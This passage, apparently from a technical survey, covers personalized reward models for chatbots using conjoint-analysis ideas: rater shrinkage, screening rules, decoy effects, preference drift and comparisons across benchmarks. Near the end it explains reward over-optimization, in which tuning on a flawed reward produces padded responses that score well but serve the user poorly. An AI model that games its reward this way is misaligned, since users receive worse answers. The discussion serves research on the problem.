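On PRISM, offsets have a variance of 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point slider), and individual ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. For a rater with five ratings, the error variance of the offset is about $23.5^2/5=110$, so the fraction is $115.7/(115.7+110)\approx 0.51$. If those ratings average 20 points above what the shared line predicts, PEBS raises its predictions for that rater by about 10 points.

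Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by repeatedly holding out a fifth of each rater's scores.

| Method | Root-mean-square error, in rating points | Reduction from the pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the gain came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets cut the error by 7.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent for shrinking only the slopes. PRISM raters therefore differ mainly in how generous they are, which has no effect on their comparisons. The gain fell to 5.88 percent when Raj held out whole conversations, a harder test because the model then has no other ratings from the same conversation.

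Shrinkage helped most when ratings were few. PEBS beat the pooled line from five ratings per rater onward, while separate lines needed 20 to match the pooled line. At about three ratings, PEBS did worse than the pooled line. Shrinkage would not do worse on average if the variances were correct, so the estimated variances are probably unreliable with so little data. Raj recommends using the pooled line until a rater has given five ratings.

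Because the offset cancels, the predicted ratings of two responses differ by $a_j(r_1-r_2)$. When the slope $a_j$ is positive, PEBS therefore predicts that the rater will prefer the response with the higher shared reward. A negative slope reverses that prediction. A rater whose scores fall as the shared reward rises can keep a negative slope after shrinkage, as one of the 1,394 raters did, with a slope of −0.33. In Raj's test, PEBS and the pooled line both predicted 68.34 percent of preferences correctly.

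Using PEBS scores in the Bradley–Terry model changed the predicted probabilities and lowered the average log-loss by 5.7 percent, but the median change in log-loss was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of users with unusual offsets. But offsets cancel when a rater compares two responses, so the improvement must come from the slopes.

A person's slope depends on their tastes as well as their scale. If Ana's tastes differ from the average rater's, her ratings will follow the shared reward only loosely, and her slope will be low even if she answers perfectly consistently.

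### Failures on some base models

PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried on PRISM, and with the same three on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It failed in a test on HelpSteer2, which contains scores for five qualities of each response, including coherence and verbosity. In this test, Raj treated each quality as a rater instead of using individual people. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error on coherence when the reward model was trained on coherence scores or on verbosity scores.

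| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |

With Llama and Yi, training on coherence gave an error more than twice the pooled line's. Those two reward models gave nearly the same score to every response. As the formula for $V_j$ shows, a line fitted to scores that hardly vary has a very uncertain slope. This may explain the failures, though Raj does not claim to have found the cause. A developer should check how widely a reward model's scores vary before fitting anyone's slope to them.

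### Where scale changes the outcome

Scale affects any model that pools users who disagree. Suppose Ana has a weight of 1.5 on sources and another user, Dev, has −3.0. When two responses differ only in sources, Ana picks the sourced one 82 percent of the time and Dev picks it 5 percent of the time. Together they pick it 43 percent of the time, so a pooled model ranks the response without sources first. If Dev's tastes are really twice as strong, a developer might accept this. But if Ana and Dev have equally strong tastes and Dev just answers more carefully, the pooled ranking favors Dev only because Dev's answers are more consistent.

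Developers cannot tell from choices alone which is true, so if they weigh users against each other, they must decide how much each user should count. One option is to rescale every user's rewards to have the same spread over a fixed set of responses. This gives everyone equal influence, but it magnifies the estimates for people who answered at random, whose small weights are mostly noise.

Scale also matters when a developer trains a language model on the size of the scores. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With penalty strength $\kappa$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\kappa}$. If the two ibuprofen answers are equally likely at first and $\kappa=0.5$, training on Ana's reward raises the share of the short, warm answer to 73 percent, and training on Cleo's raises it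 to 88 percent. Ana gets a less personalized assistant, possibly only because she answered carelessly. Conjoint analysts face a similar problem when they forecast markets. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019) found in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that predicted prices and product positioning depend heavily on scale. Earlier research had concentrated on the relative sizes of part-worths.

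A system that only ranks responses for one user doesn't need that user's scale once it has learned their trade-offs. Ana and Cleo would put any set of responses in the same order, but learning that order takes more answers from Ana. When answers to the questions split about evenly, halving a person's scale means a developer needs about four times as many answers to estimate the trade-offs equally well.

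## When preferences are not a weighted sum

Nearly every method so far treats utility as a weighted sum of an option's features. This describes people correctly only if enough of one good quality can make up for any bad one, people consider every option and feature, and their weights stay the same from one question to the next. Marketing researchers and economists have found people who break each of these conditions. Researchers still use the weighted sum, largely because it often predicts choices well even when people decide in some other way.

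### Rejecting an option outright

Many shoppers rule out some products before they compare the rest. In 2004 Timothy Gilbride and Greg Allenby added this step to choice-based conjoint analysis. In their conjunctive screening rule, each person has a minimum $\gamma_m$ for every attribute $m$, and option $j$ stays in the running only if

$$x_{jm}>\gamma_m\quad\text{for every } m$$

The person then picks the remaining option with the highest utility, which is still a weighted sum. The analyst estimates the thresholds along with the part-worths, using a population prior for both.

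Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, fitted this model to three surveys, including Gilbride and Allenby's own camera survey. Respondents answered 10 or 12 questions, plus two holdouts, and could always choose none of the products.

| Survey | Respondents | Share who screened | Holdouts predicted, weighted sum | Holdouts predicted, with screening |
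|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 148 | 82% | 58.2% | 62.0% |
| Printers | 121 | 68% | 56.3% | 58.5% |
| Cameras | 302 | 72% | 44.2% | 45.6% |

According to the model, most people screened on at least one attribute, but accounting for this improved predictions only slightly. The gains were about 11 choices out of 296 for smartphones, 5 out of 242 for printers and 8 out of 604 for cameras.

The models disagreed much more about price. In the camera survey, the weighted sum implied that people preferred cheaper cameras, while the screening model implied that they slightly preferred expensive ones among the cameras that passed the screen. Wamhoff and Baumgartner then allowed maximums as well as minimums. In this version, about two-thirds of respondents rejected cameras for being too cheap, presumably because a low price suggested poor quality, and people again preferred cheaper cameras among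 those that passed. The holdout predictions hardly changed. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunctive Models Heterogeneous Consumers* (2005) reports a similar pattern for more flexible screening models, which predicted as well as linear ones but could imply different market shares.

A weighted sum can imitate a veto with a very large negative weight, but a few answers rarely produce a weight that large. Factual errors and refusals are the obvious candidates for a veto in judging chatbot responses. Suppose Ana rejects any response with a factual error. She compares five pairs that differ only in whether a response contains an error, and she picks the correct response each time. If the population prior has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, the most probable weight on errors is −1.45. Now she compares a warm response that cites sources but contains an error with a plain, unsourced, correct one. With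 her weights of 1.0 on warmth and 1.5 on sources, the first response leads by 1.05, so the model predicts a 74 percent chance that she will pick it, even though she would always reject it. A developer who tunes a language model on this reward will tend to get responses that are attractive except for a factual error.

If nearly all users reject errors, the prior mean for the weight on errors will be strongly negative and the problem largely disappears. A developer can also check for errors before scoring responses. Vetoes held by only a few users, such as rejecting any response with emoji, are harder to learn. Learned reward features help somewhat because they can be complicated functions of the text, so one of them could drop sharply whenever emoji appear. But the prior still shrinks an unusual user's weight on that feature toward the average.

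Some rules combine several conditions. Under disjunctions of conjunctions, which John Hauser and others proposed in 2010, an option passes if it meets any one of several sets of requirements. A user might accept a response if it is short, or if it is long but opens with a summary. Such rules take many questions to learn. With ten yes-or-no features, each of which a rule can require, forbid or ignore, there are $3^{10}=59,049$ possible sets of requirements. Identifying the right set takes at least 16 yes-or-no answers, even from someone who never makes mistakes, and rules with two sets take about twice as many. Better questions can reduce the number of wasted answers, and *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* develops question designs for people who first screen the options and then weigh up those that remain.

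There seems to be no published test of screening rules on people's choices between chatbot responses. In conjoint analysis, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* compared two types of screening model on a commercial survey. Screening followed by a weighted sum did better than elimination by aspects, in which people discard options one attribute level at a time until only one option is left.

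### Options and features that people skip

People also choose without considering every option. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, studied households' choices of deductible in car collision insurance. They knew which deductibles the insurer offered but not which ones each household considered. They assumed only that each household considers at least $\kappa$ of the $n$ options. It must then choose one of its $n-\kappa+1$ favorites, because it overlooks at most $n-\kappa$ options.

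More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered the whole menu. Once the model allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, whereas some earlier estimates of risk aversion had seemed implausibly high. Because the model assumes so little, the data generally narrow preferences down to a range instead of a single value.

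Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem, since a person who reads both responses has considered every option. Choices among four responses, as in Community Alignment, are more prone to it. If an annotator reads only two of the four, the winner could be their first, second or third favorite. A developer who converts that choice into three pairs, the winner against each loser, would train on two pairs the annotator never judged.

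More data from each person can narrow the range. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, give conditions under which choices in two lines of insurance identify the distribution of preferences. Each household must have the same preferences in both lines, and prices must vary enough between the lines. Within each broad type of decision-maker, the options people consider must also not depend on their preferences. This last condition is doubtful for chatbot users, who may skip long responses because they dislike length.

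People can also ignore features. *Discrete Choice in Marketing through the Lens of Rational Inattention* (2023) treats this as a sensible response to the effort of processing information, so which attributes people ignore depends on the options. In a chatbot response, length and formatting are easy to see, but checking a source takes effort. Suppose Ana notices only 30 percent of the time whether a response cites sources. When two responses differ only in sources, she picks the sourced one 82 percent of the time if she notices and 50 percent if she doesn't, or 60 percent overall. Her apparent weight on sources falls from 1.5 to 0.39. If she always notices length, she seems willing to accept only 77 extra words for sources, when she would accept 300 if she were paying attention. The lower estimate may predict her next hasty choice well, but it is a poor guide to which response would serve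 her better.

### When a third option changes the choice

In the logit model, the odds of choosing option $j$ over option $k$ are $e^{V_j-V_k}$, whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies a weaker property, regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one.

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed that people violate even regularity. They gave 153 students choices in six product categories, with two attributes per product. One choice was between a beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 (the target) and a beer at $2.60 with a rating of 70 (the competitor). Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor, which costs more.

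Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them made the targets more popular. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, by about 9 percentage points on average. For one car, it rose from 44 to 66 percent. The logit model predicts that it would fall from 44 to 43 percent if 2 percent of people chose the decoy. Decoys that were worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, raised its share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on the target's stronger attribute raised it by 4 points, which was not significant.

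Ninety-three of the students faced the same choices again two weeks later, without the decoys. The effect was smaller this time. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated their earlier answers.

Similar options cause the opposite problem. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of three one-word messages: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Someone who is equally likely to pick "dog" or "cat" should still pick "dog" half the time after "feline" is added, because it only duplicates "cat". The logit model cuts the share of "dog" to a third. Letting weights differ between people can fix this for a population, but it cannot produce a decoy effect. If adding an option lowers every individual's chance of choosing the target, it also lowers the population average.

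Neither effect can arise in a comparison of two responses, because both require a third option. Both could arise when annotators choose among four responses, particularly if the responses come from the same model and two are nearly identical or one is a weaker version of another. No published experiment seems to have added a decoy to a set of chatbot responses and asked people to choose.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

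Suppose Ana's weight on sources is 1.5 for medical questions and zero for recipes, and her comparisons are split evenly between the two. When two responses differ only in whether they cite sources, she picks the sourced one 82 percent of the time for medical questions and 50 percent of the time for recipes. A model with a single weight on sources estimates that weight at 0.66 and predicts that she picks the sourced response 66 percent of the time for both.

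Giving each kind of prompt its own weights solves this but leaves more weights to estimate. With eight features and five kinds of prompt, each user has 40 weights instead of eight. Hierarchical Bayes could make these weights easier to estimate by shrinking a user's weights for each kind of prompt toward that user's own average. Alternatively, the shared features can depend on the prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' PAL-B, so that each user still has only a few weights. This works if users who have similar preferences for answers to medical questions also have similar preferences for recipes.

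*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) instead states the context explicitly. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. The paper notes that human annotators agree on as few as 65 percent of comparisons and attributes the disagreement partly to missing context. It introduces datasets in which a change of context reverses the preferred response, and uses them to test whether models follow the context. These tests do not measure how much one person's weights change between prompts, which a developer would need to know before adding 32 weights per user.

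### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Psychologists have long argued that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Sometimes people have no preference and answer anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in language model data.

PRISM reports 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same participant. In 20 percent of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point slider. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The overall rate is less alarming than this example, because a random error in every rating with a standard deviation of just 8 points would produce about the same rate.

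Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 such inconsistencies involving identical exchanges. Judging mostly by content, they classified 57 percent as answers with no preference behind them and 32 percent as preferences formed on the spot. For example, they assume no preference behind an inconsistent rating of a greeting, because people have little to prefer in a greeting. A neutral answer about a celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive, so they classify an inconsistent rating of it as a preference formed on the spot.

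Ratings also depended on wording. In PluriHarms, 17 percent of harm ratings for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased, so averaging will not remove it. But the rating scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

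The logit model already allows for inconsistent answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They object that the model treats this person's answers in the same way as answers with no preference behind them and answers that follow wording or order. If a user has no preference between two options, the logit model can represent this as a utility difference of zero, so asking about them wastes a question but doesn't bias the weights. Answers that follow wording or order do more harm to a personal reward model, because they bias the weights unless the developer varies these cues at random.

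Preferences can also form during a questionnaire. Respondents who are learning what matters to them should answer more consistently as they go, while tired ones should answer less consistently or rely on one feature that is easy to judge, such as length. An analyst can use Swait and Louviere's test to distinguish a change in scale from a change in trade-offs by treating the first and second halves of the questionnaire as the two groups.

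### Tastes that change over months

The best evidence on whether people's preferences last comes from asking them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people selected the actions they wanted a research agent to take, and did so again five months later. Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants their own earlier descriptions of how an AI model should behave and asked whether these still represented their preferences. The table includes the product choices that students repeated in a study by Huber and colleagues.

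| What people repeated | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of responses, strong preference at first | 3 days | 73.9% on the same side |
| Comparisons of responses, slight preference at first | 3 days | 58.6% on the same side |
| Choices between two products, at first with a decoy | 2 weeks | 80% the same |
| Actions for a research agent | 5 months | F1 score of 0.672 |
| Description of ideal AI behavior | 22 months | 92% said it still held |

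The F1 score combines the share of original selections that reappeared later with the share of later selections that matched the originals, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. These measures are not directly comparable, but general statements seem to last far better than particular choices. That may be partly because people only had to agree with a statement they had already written, whereas those making particular choices had to choose again.

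Tastes are unlikely to change much in three days, so most of the reversals in the first two rows are probably response error. A developer who sees a user's choices change after five months can't assume the user's tastes have changed. Telling response error from a change in taste requires repeating the same choices after both short and long gaps. *DRACULA* argues that the changes it found were more than noise, because people's aims and audiences shift.

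Given each user's history, GPT-5 predicted the original selections with a score of 0.664, about as well as the users' own later selections did. More accurate prediction may still be possible, because the users' own scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945 and GPT-5 did poorly on some of the most consistent users.

Using an answer may also change how people judge it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a field study in which participants often revised their ratings after acting on a response, especially for accuracy and relevance. A comparison made on first reading cannot reflect what the user learns later, such as that a confident answer was wrong.

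If tastes drift steadily, older answers should count for less. Suppose a user's weight changes at random, with a variance of 0.25 per month, and a batch of answers estimates it with an error variance of 3. After a year, the error variance relative to the current weight is $3+12\times0.25=6$, so the old estimate should count half as much as a new one. LoRe and PReF weight old and new comparisons equally. Discounting by age would still miss sudden changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests these with simulated users whose preferences change after life events, and a model must infer the new preference before the user states it. The benchmark bases its rates of change on data from real people followed over time.

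### Dropping the utility formula

When the value of one feature depends on another, an analyst can add a weight for each pair of features. That adds 28 weights for eight features and 190 for FaRM's 20, far more than a single user's answers can determine.

Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design*, avoid specifying a utility formula at all. Their gradient-based survey searches for the combination of yes-or-no features that would win the most customers. For each feature $k$, the program keeps a probability $\pi_k=\sigma(\phi_k)$ that the best product has it. Each question works as follows:

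1. The program draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for every feature.
2. It builds one product from the features with $u_k>1-\pi_k$ and another from those with $u_k<\pi_k$.
3. A respondent picks one of the two.
4. The program adds $\eta(u_k-\tfrac12)$ to each $\phi_k$ if the respondent picked the first product, and subtracts it otherwise. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

When $\pi_k=0.5$, the two products always differ on feature $k$. When $\pi_k=0.9$, they differ one time in five, so the questions focus on features still in doubt. If $\pi_k=0.5$, $u_k=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, only the first product has the feature, and $\pi_k$ rises to 0.57 if the respondent picks that product. Over many answers, these small updates move the probabilities toward a product that more people would choose, however the features combine.

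Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents who answered ten questions each. With ten features, it found the best product using fewer than 100 respondents, or 1,000 answers, whether or not utility was a weighted sum. A neural network that estimated utility from random questions needed 500 to 4,000 respondents. When utility was a weighted sum, the ordinary logit model and hierarchical Bayes did better with few respondents, but this advantage disappeared at around 70. When features interacted, both models chose poor products, and more data did not help.

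The interactions in that test were very strong, though. Each feature raised a product's value by about 1 on average, and each pair of features lowered it by about 1, so a product with one feature was worth about 1 and a product with all ten was worth about −35. An additive model that recommends every feature with a positive weight is bound to fail in such a market, but milder interactions would do it less harm.

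The survey also cannot score two arbitrary responses, as a reward model must, because it finds one good product without estimating utilities. Its personalized version chooses a product based on a person's known characteristics, and in the simulation those characteristics were a direct transformation of the person's preferences. A chatbot developer could use the method to choose a default style for everyone, with a language model adding or removing features such as headings and summaries. But the method needs far too many answers to work for a single new user who answers twenty questions.

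## How well individual estimates predict real choices

Part-worths can fit a person's answers closely and still predict their later choices badly. Marketing researchers therefore test them in several ways, some much closer to a real purchase than others. Evaluations of personal reward models can also be ranked by how close they are to a real choice.

| Test | Conjoint analysis | Personal reward models |
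|---|---|---|
| Recovering known weights | Simulated shoppers whose part-worths the researcher sets | Simulated users, as in PersonalLLM |
| Holdouts | Choices from the same survey, kept out of estimation | Held-out pairs in PRISM or Community Alignment |
| Choices with consequences | Respondents keep the product they pick | Users judge responses written for them |
| Later behavior | Sales after launch | Continued use of a personalized assistant |

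Researchers can compare estimated weights with true ones only in simulation, and the comparison can reveal errors even when the weights predict choices well. In one test on simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's own fitted weights predicted 91 percent of held-out choices. But in runs that measured how well the fitted weights matched users' true tastes, about half of users had weights closer in direction to someone else's true taste than to their own. A developer who wants to tell users what the assistant has inferred about them needs weights that match their true tastes as well as predict their choices.

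Holdout choices come from the same real people, in the same survey, as the choices used to fit the model. A respondent who always picks the cheapest option to finish quickly will do so in the holdouts too, so a model that learns this habit will score well without predicting what that person buys.

Training data can also leak into the holdout set. One choice among four responses yields three pairs with the same winner, so if two of them go into training, the model is tested on a winning response it was trained on. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole conversation turns. In a harder test, they fitted the shared part of the reward to PRISM and used it to predict choices in Community Alignment. It got 59.8 percent right, compared with 63.6 percent for the pretrained reward model, so fitting to PRISM made the predictions worse. A shared reward fitted to Community Alignment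 itself got 70.5 percent right.

### The laptop bag experiment

*Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment that covers the full range of predictive tests. It tested an early version of the polyhedral method, designed for questions that ask how strongly a person prefers one of two products.

In simulations with few questions, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best in every condition. With many questions, a fixed efficient design sometimes beat them. Estimates from the analytic center did well when tastes varied a lot or answers contained little error.

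The field test involved 330 people and laptop bags that were not yet on the market:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each person to polyhedral questions, a fixed design or Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, and the person answered the questions online.
2. Each person also answered holdout questions.
3. Each person received $100 and chose one of five bags. Someone who chose a $75 bag, for example, would get the bag and $25 in cash.

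The five bags formed a Pareto set, meaning that none was at least as good as another on every attribute, including price. No bag could therefore be ruled out for being both worse and more expensive than another, so guessing would be right one time in five.

The results from the holdouts and the bag choices agreed with each other and with the simulations, and polyhedral questions did better in both. The best estimation method depended on which questions people had answered, but hierarchical Bayes performed well throughout. The agreement between holdouts and choices with real money is encouraging for developers who can only use holdouts. However, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences between designs. With about 110 people per group and half of the bag choices predicted correctly, the difference in accuracy between two groups would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage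 points.

The manufacturer later launched the bags, partly because of the study, and Toubia and colleagues report that sales of the features were consistent with the predictions. This comparison tests predictions of total sales rather than individual choices, since most buyers were not respondents. It also covers only the features the manufacturer decided to sell.

### Giving people a reason to answer carefully

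Researchers can also attach consequences to the survey questions, a method called incentive-aligned conjoint analysis. In 2005 Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested this on diners in a Chinese restaurant. Some answered hypothetical questions about dinner specials, while others knew they might have to eat and pay for a meal they had picked. The second group's answers better predicted what they chose afterwards, and a second experiment with snacks confirmed the result.

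That procedure works only if the researcher can supply the options in the survey. In 2007, Ding published an alternative that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a person's answers to estimate the most they would pay for that product, then draws a price at random. If the price is below the estimate, the person buys the product at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose a music player is worth $60 to someone. If their answers imply $80 and the price comes out at $70, they buy it and lose $10. If their answers imply $40 and the price comes out at $50, they don't buy it and miss a gain of $10. They therefore do best when their answers reflect what the player is worth to them.

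People whose choices have real consequences have a reason to read carefully, so their answers should contain less response error. Their trade-offs may also change, because it is easier to spend imaginary money than real money. The wine study's 1 in 200 chance of a prize was a weaker incentive of the same kind.

Language models can produce any option at almost no cost, so the restaurant procedure would be easy to copy. A user could ask about something they need and receive only the response they pick. PRISM partly did this, because the model a participant rated highest continued the conversation. But participants were paid to take part and may not have needed the advice.

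### The ceiling set by people's own inconsistency

No model can predict choices perfectly if people contradict themselves. Asking people the same question twice shows roughly where the limit is.

Let $p$ be the chance that a person picks the option they usually prefer in a given pair, so that $p$ is at least one half. The best possible model always predicts that option, and its accuracy $C$ is the average of $p$ over pairs. The person gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and $A$ is the average of that. If the two answers are independent and tastes do not change in between,

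$$A\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is lowest if people are certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, and highest if every pair is equally hard.

When people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same response 68 percent of the time overall, which puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 68 and 80 percent. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons, and the ceiling for forced choices may be higher because people could answer "about the same" the second time. The students in Huber and colleagues' study made the same product choice again 80 percent of the time, which implies a ceiling between 80 and 89 percent.

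A developer who ignores the ceiling on accuracy will misread the scores. If a pooled model scores 60 percent and a personal one 62, the gain looks negligible against a maximum of 100, but it is a fifth of the possible improvement if the ceiling is 70. A developer can raise the ceiling by dropping doubtful pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tests models only on pairs in which the person called one response much better. This makes the scores more reliable, but they do not measure how well a model predicts the slight preferences that people have between most decent answers.

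### Published accuracies side by side

Two papers tested several personalized reward models on the same three datasets: PersonalLLM, PRISM and TL;DR. The last of these records real workers' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues give the number of answers per person in their tests:

| Dataset | Training users | Answers per training user | New users | Answers per new user |
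|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 1,000 | 9 |
| TL;DR | 20 real | 100 or 150 | 20 | 50 |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 643 | about 4 |

Lee and colleagues also used 100 or 150 answers per training user on TL;DR. The next table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly. The results are for the most diverse simulated users and, on TL;DR, 150 answers per training user. The two papers used different base language models, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

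| Model | PersonalLLM (Lee) | PersonalLLM (Bose) | TL;DR (Lee) | TL;DR (Bose) | PRISM (Lee) | PRISM (Bose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the dataset | 58.9 | 76.1 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| Pooled model | 90.5 | 86.4 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 86.5 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 86.5 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 93.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 71.0 |
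| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.1 | | 62.4 | | 61.6 | |

Lee and colleagues also tested PReF on simulated users. It predicted 94.4 percent of choices for the users it was trained on but only 81.1 percent for new ones, 9 points below the pooled model. They left PReF out of a closer analysis of new PRISM users because its results were unstable.

Each paper's own method scores highest in the columns reporting that paper's results. LoRe beat the pooled model by 10 points on PRISM in the paper that introduced it, but scored half a point below the pooled model in Lee and colleagues' test. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's code that affected the earlier figures, so the later ones are more credible. VPL and PAL never beat the pooled model by more than 0.6 points, and often scored below it.

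Variational Reward Factorization has the best results in Lee and colleagues' tests, and its gains were much larger on simulated users:

| Dataset | Users | Gain over the pooled model | Share of the pooled model's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 4.6 points | 48% |
| TL;DR | Real | 2.0 points | 5% |
| PRISM | Real | 1.4 points | 4% |

On real users, the gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.5 to 1.1 points for each model. Some of the gains may also not come from learning about the individual. On PRISM, the method's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had given only one answer. One answer is very little evidence about a person's weights, so much of that lead probably comes from a better population prior or better shared features.

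The size of the simulated gain also depends on a parameter researchers choose, which controls how unequal each PersonalLLM user's ten weights are. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. When the weights were more even, the gain fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points.

The simulated comparisons are also easy. In Bose and colleagues' version, the model has to distinguish a user's favorite of eight responses from their least favorite. Suppose a pooled model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with a user's utilities, both are normally distributed, and the user makes no errors. The model will then correctly predict 67 percent of choices between two random responses, but about 86 percent between the best and worst of eight. This helps explain how a model with no information about the individual can reach 90 percent.

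These datasets can support only averages over many users. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out pairs per PRISM user, so the accuracy for one person has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A developer cannot tell which users a personal model helps from so few pairs.

### Benchmarks built around individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular person wants. It contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about art, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes criteria for what each asker wanted in an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response in each pair to satisfy those criteria and the other to avoid them. Human annotators then scored both responses from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote any that were unsatisfactory.

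Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result of any reward model, 75.9 percent on lifestyle questions, and averaged about 75 percent over all the pairs. Most models scored between 60 and 75 percent.

These figures are less informative about personalization than they seem, because the main test did not give the models the user's history. A model that knows nothing about the asker can do better than chance only if some responses are better for people in general. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between personal criteria and common preferences. They describe the two responses in a pair as equal in general quality, but their annotators scored the rejected ones lower on every measure:

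| Measure | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Personal criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The ranges cover the three subjects. The gaps in general quality are far smaller than the gap in personal criteria, but a reward model could use those differences in quality to pick the right response without any information about the user.

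Ma and colleagues also trained several personalized models. VPL was correct 58 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the subject, and PAL performed at chance. Neither result fairly tests learning from comparisons, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt both methods to that. The users also never chose between the responses. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognize an answer that meets stated criteria, which is a different task from inferring Ana's weights from her choices.

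*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares reward models with human ratings of personalized responses. Three small language models trained as reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, roughly the same as judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If scores and ratings were normally distributed, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would order about 60 percent of pairs correctly, which is close to the accuracies on PRISM. The raters were trained annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another. The paper concludes that the person who receives a personalized response should ideally judge it.

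### From choosing between responses to writing them

Developers use reward models to produce better responses, either by generating several and keeping the highest-scoring one or by tuning a language model on the scores. Both are harder than predicting which of two given responses a person will choose.

In the earlier example where longer responses were always more detailed, the fitted weights on length and detail were 0.06 and 0.24, while Ana's true weights were −0.5 and 0.8. A holdout test with pairs of the same kind cannot reveal this error. Suppose a developer now uses the model to improve an answer.

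| Change to the answer | Change in the model's score | Change in Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 200 more words and two more levels of detail | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1,000 more words, no more detail | +0.6 | −5.0 |

The reward model scores the two changes equally, but Ana would choose the first result over the second more than 99 times in 100. The model's errors on length and detail cancel for the first change, which resembles the pairs she compared, but not for the second, which is unlike anything in the data. If responses like the second are an easy way to raise the score, training a language model on that score will produce them, a problem called over-optimization.

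How much damage it does depends on how far the developer pushes. Keeping the best of a few responses is fairly safe, because the original model wrote all of them and may never have produced 1,000 words of padding. Reinforcement learning can make responses common that were once very rare. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the tuned model's responses have become than they were under the original model. Keeping the best of $N$ responses moves the distribution by about

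$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

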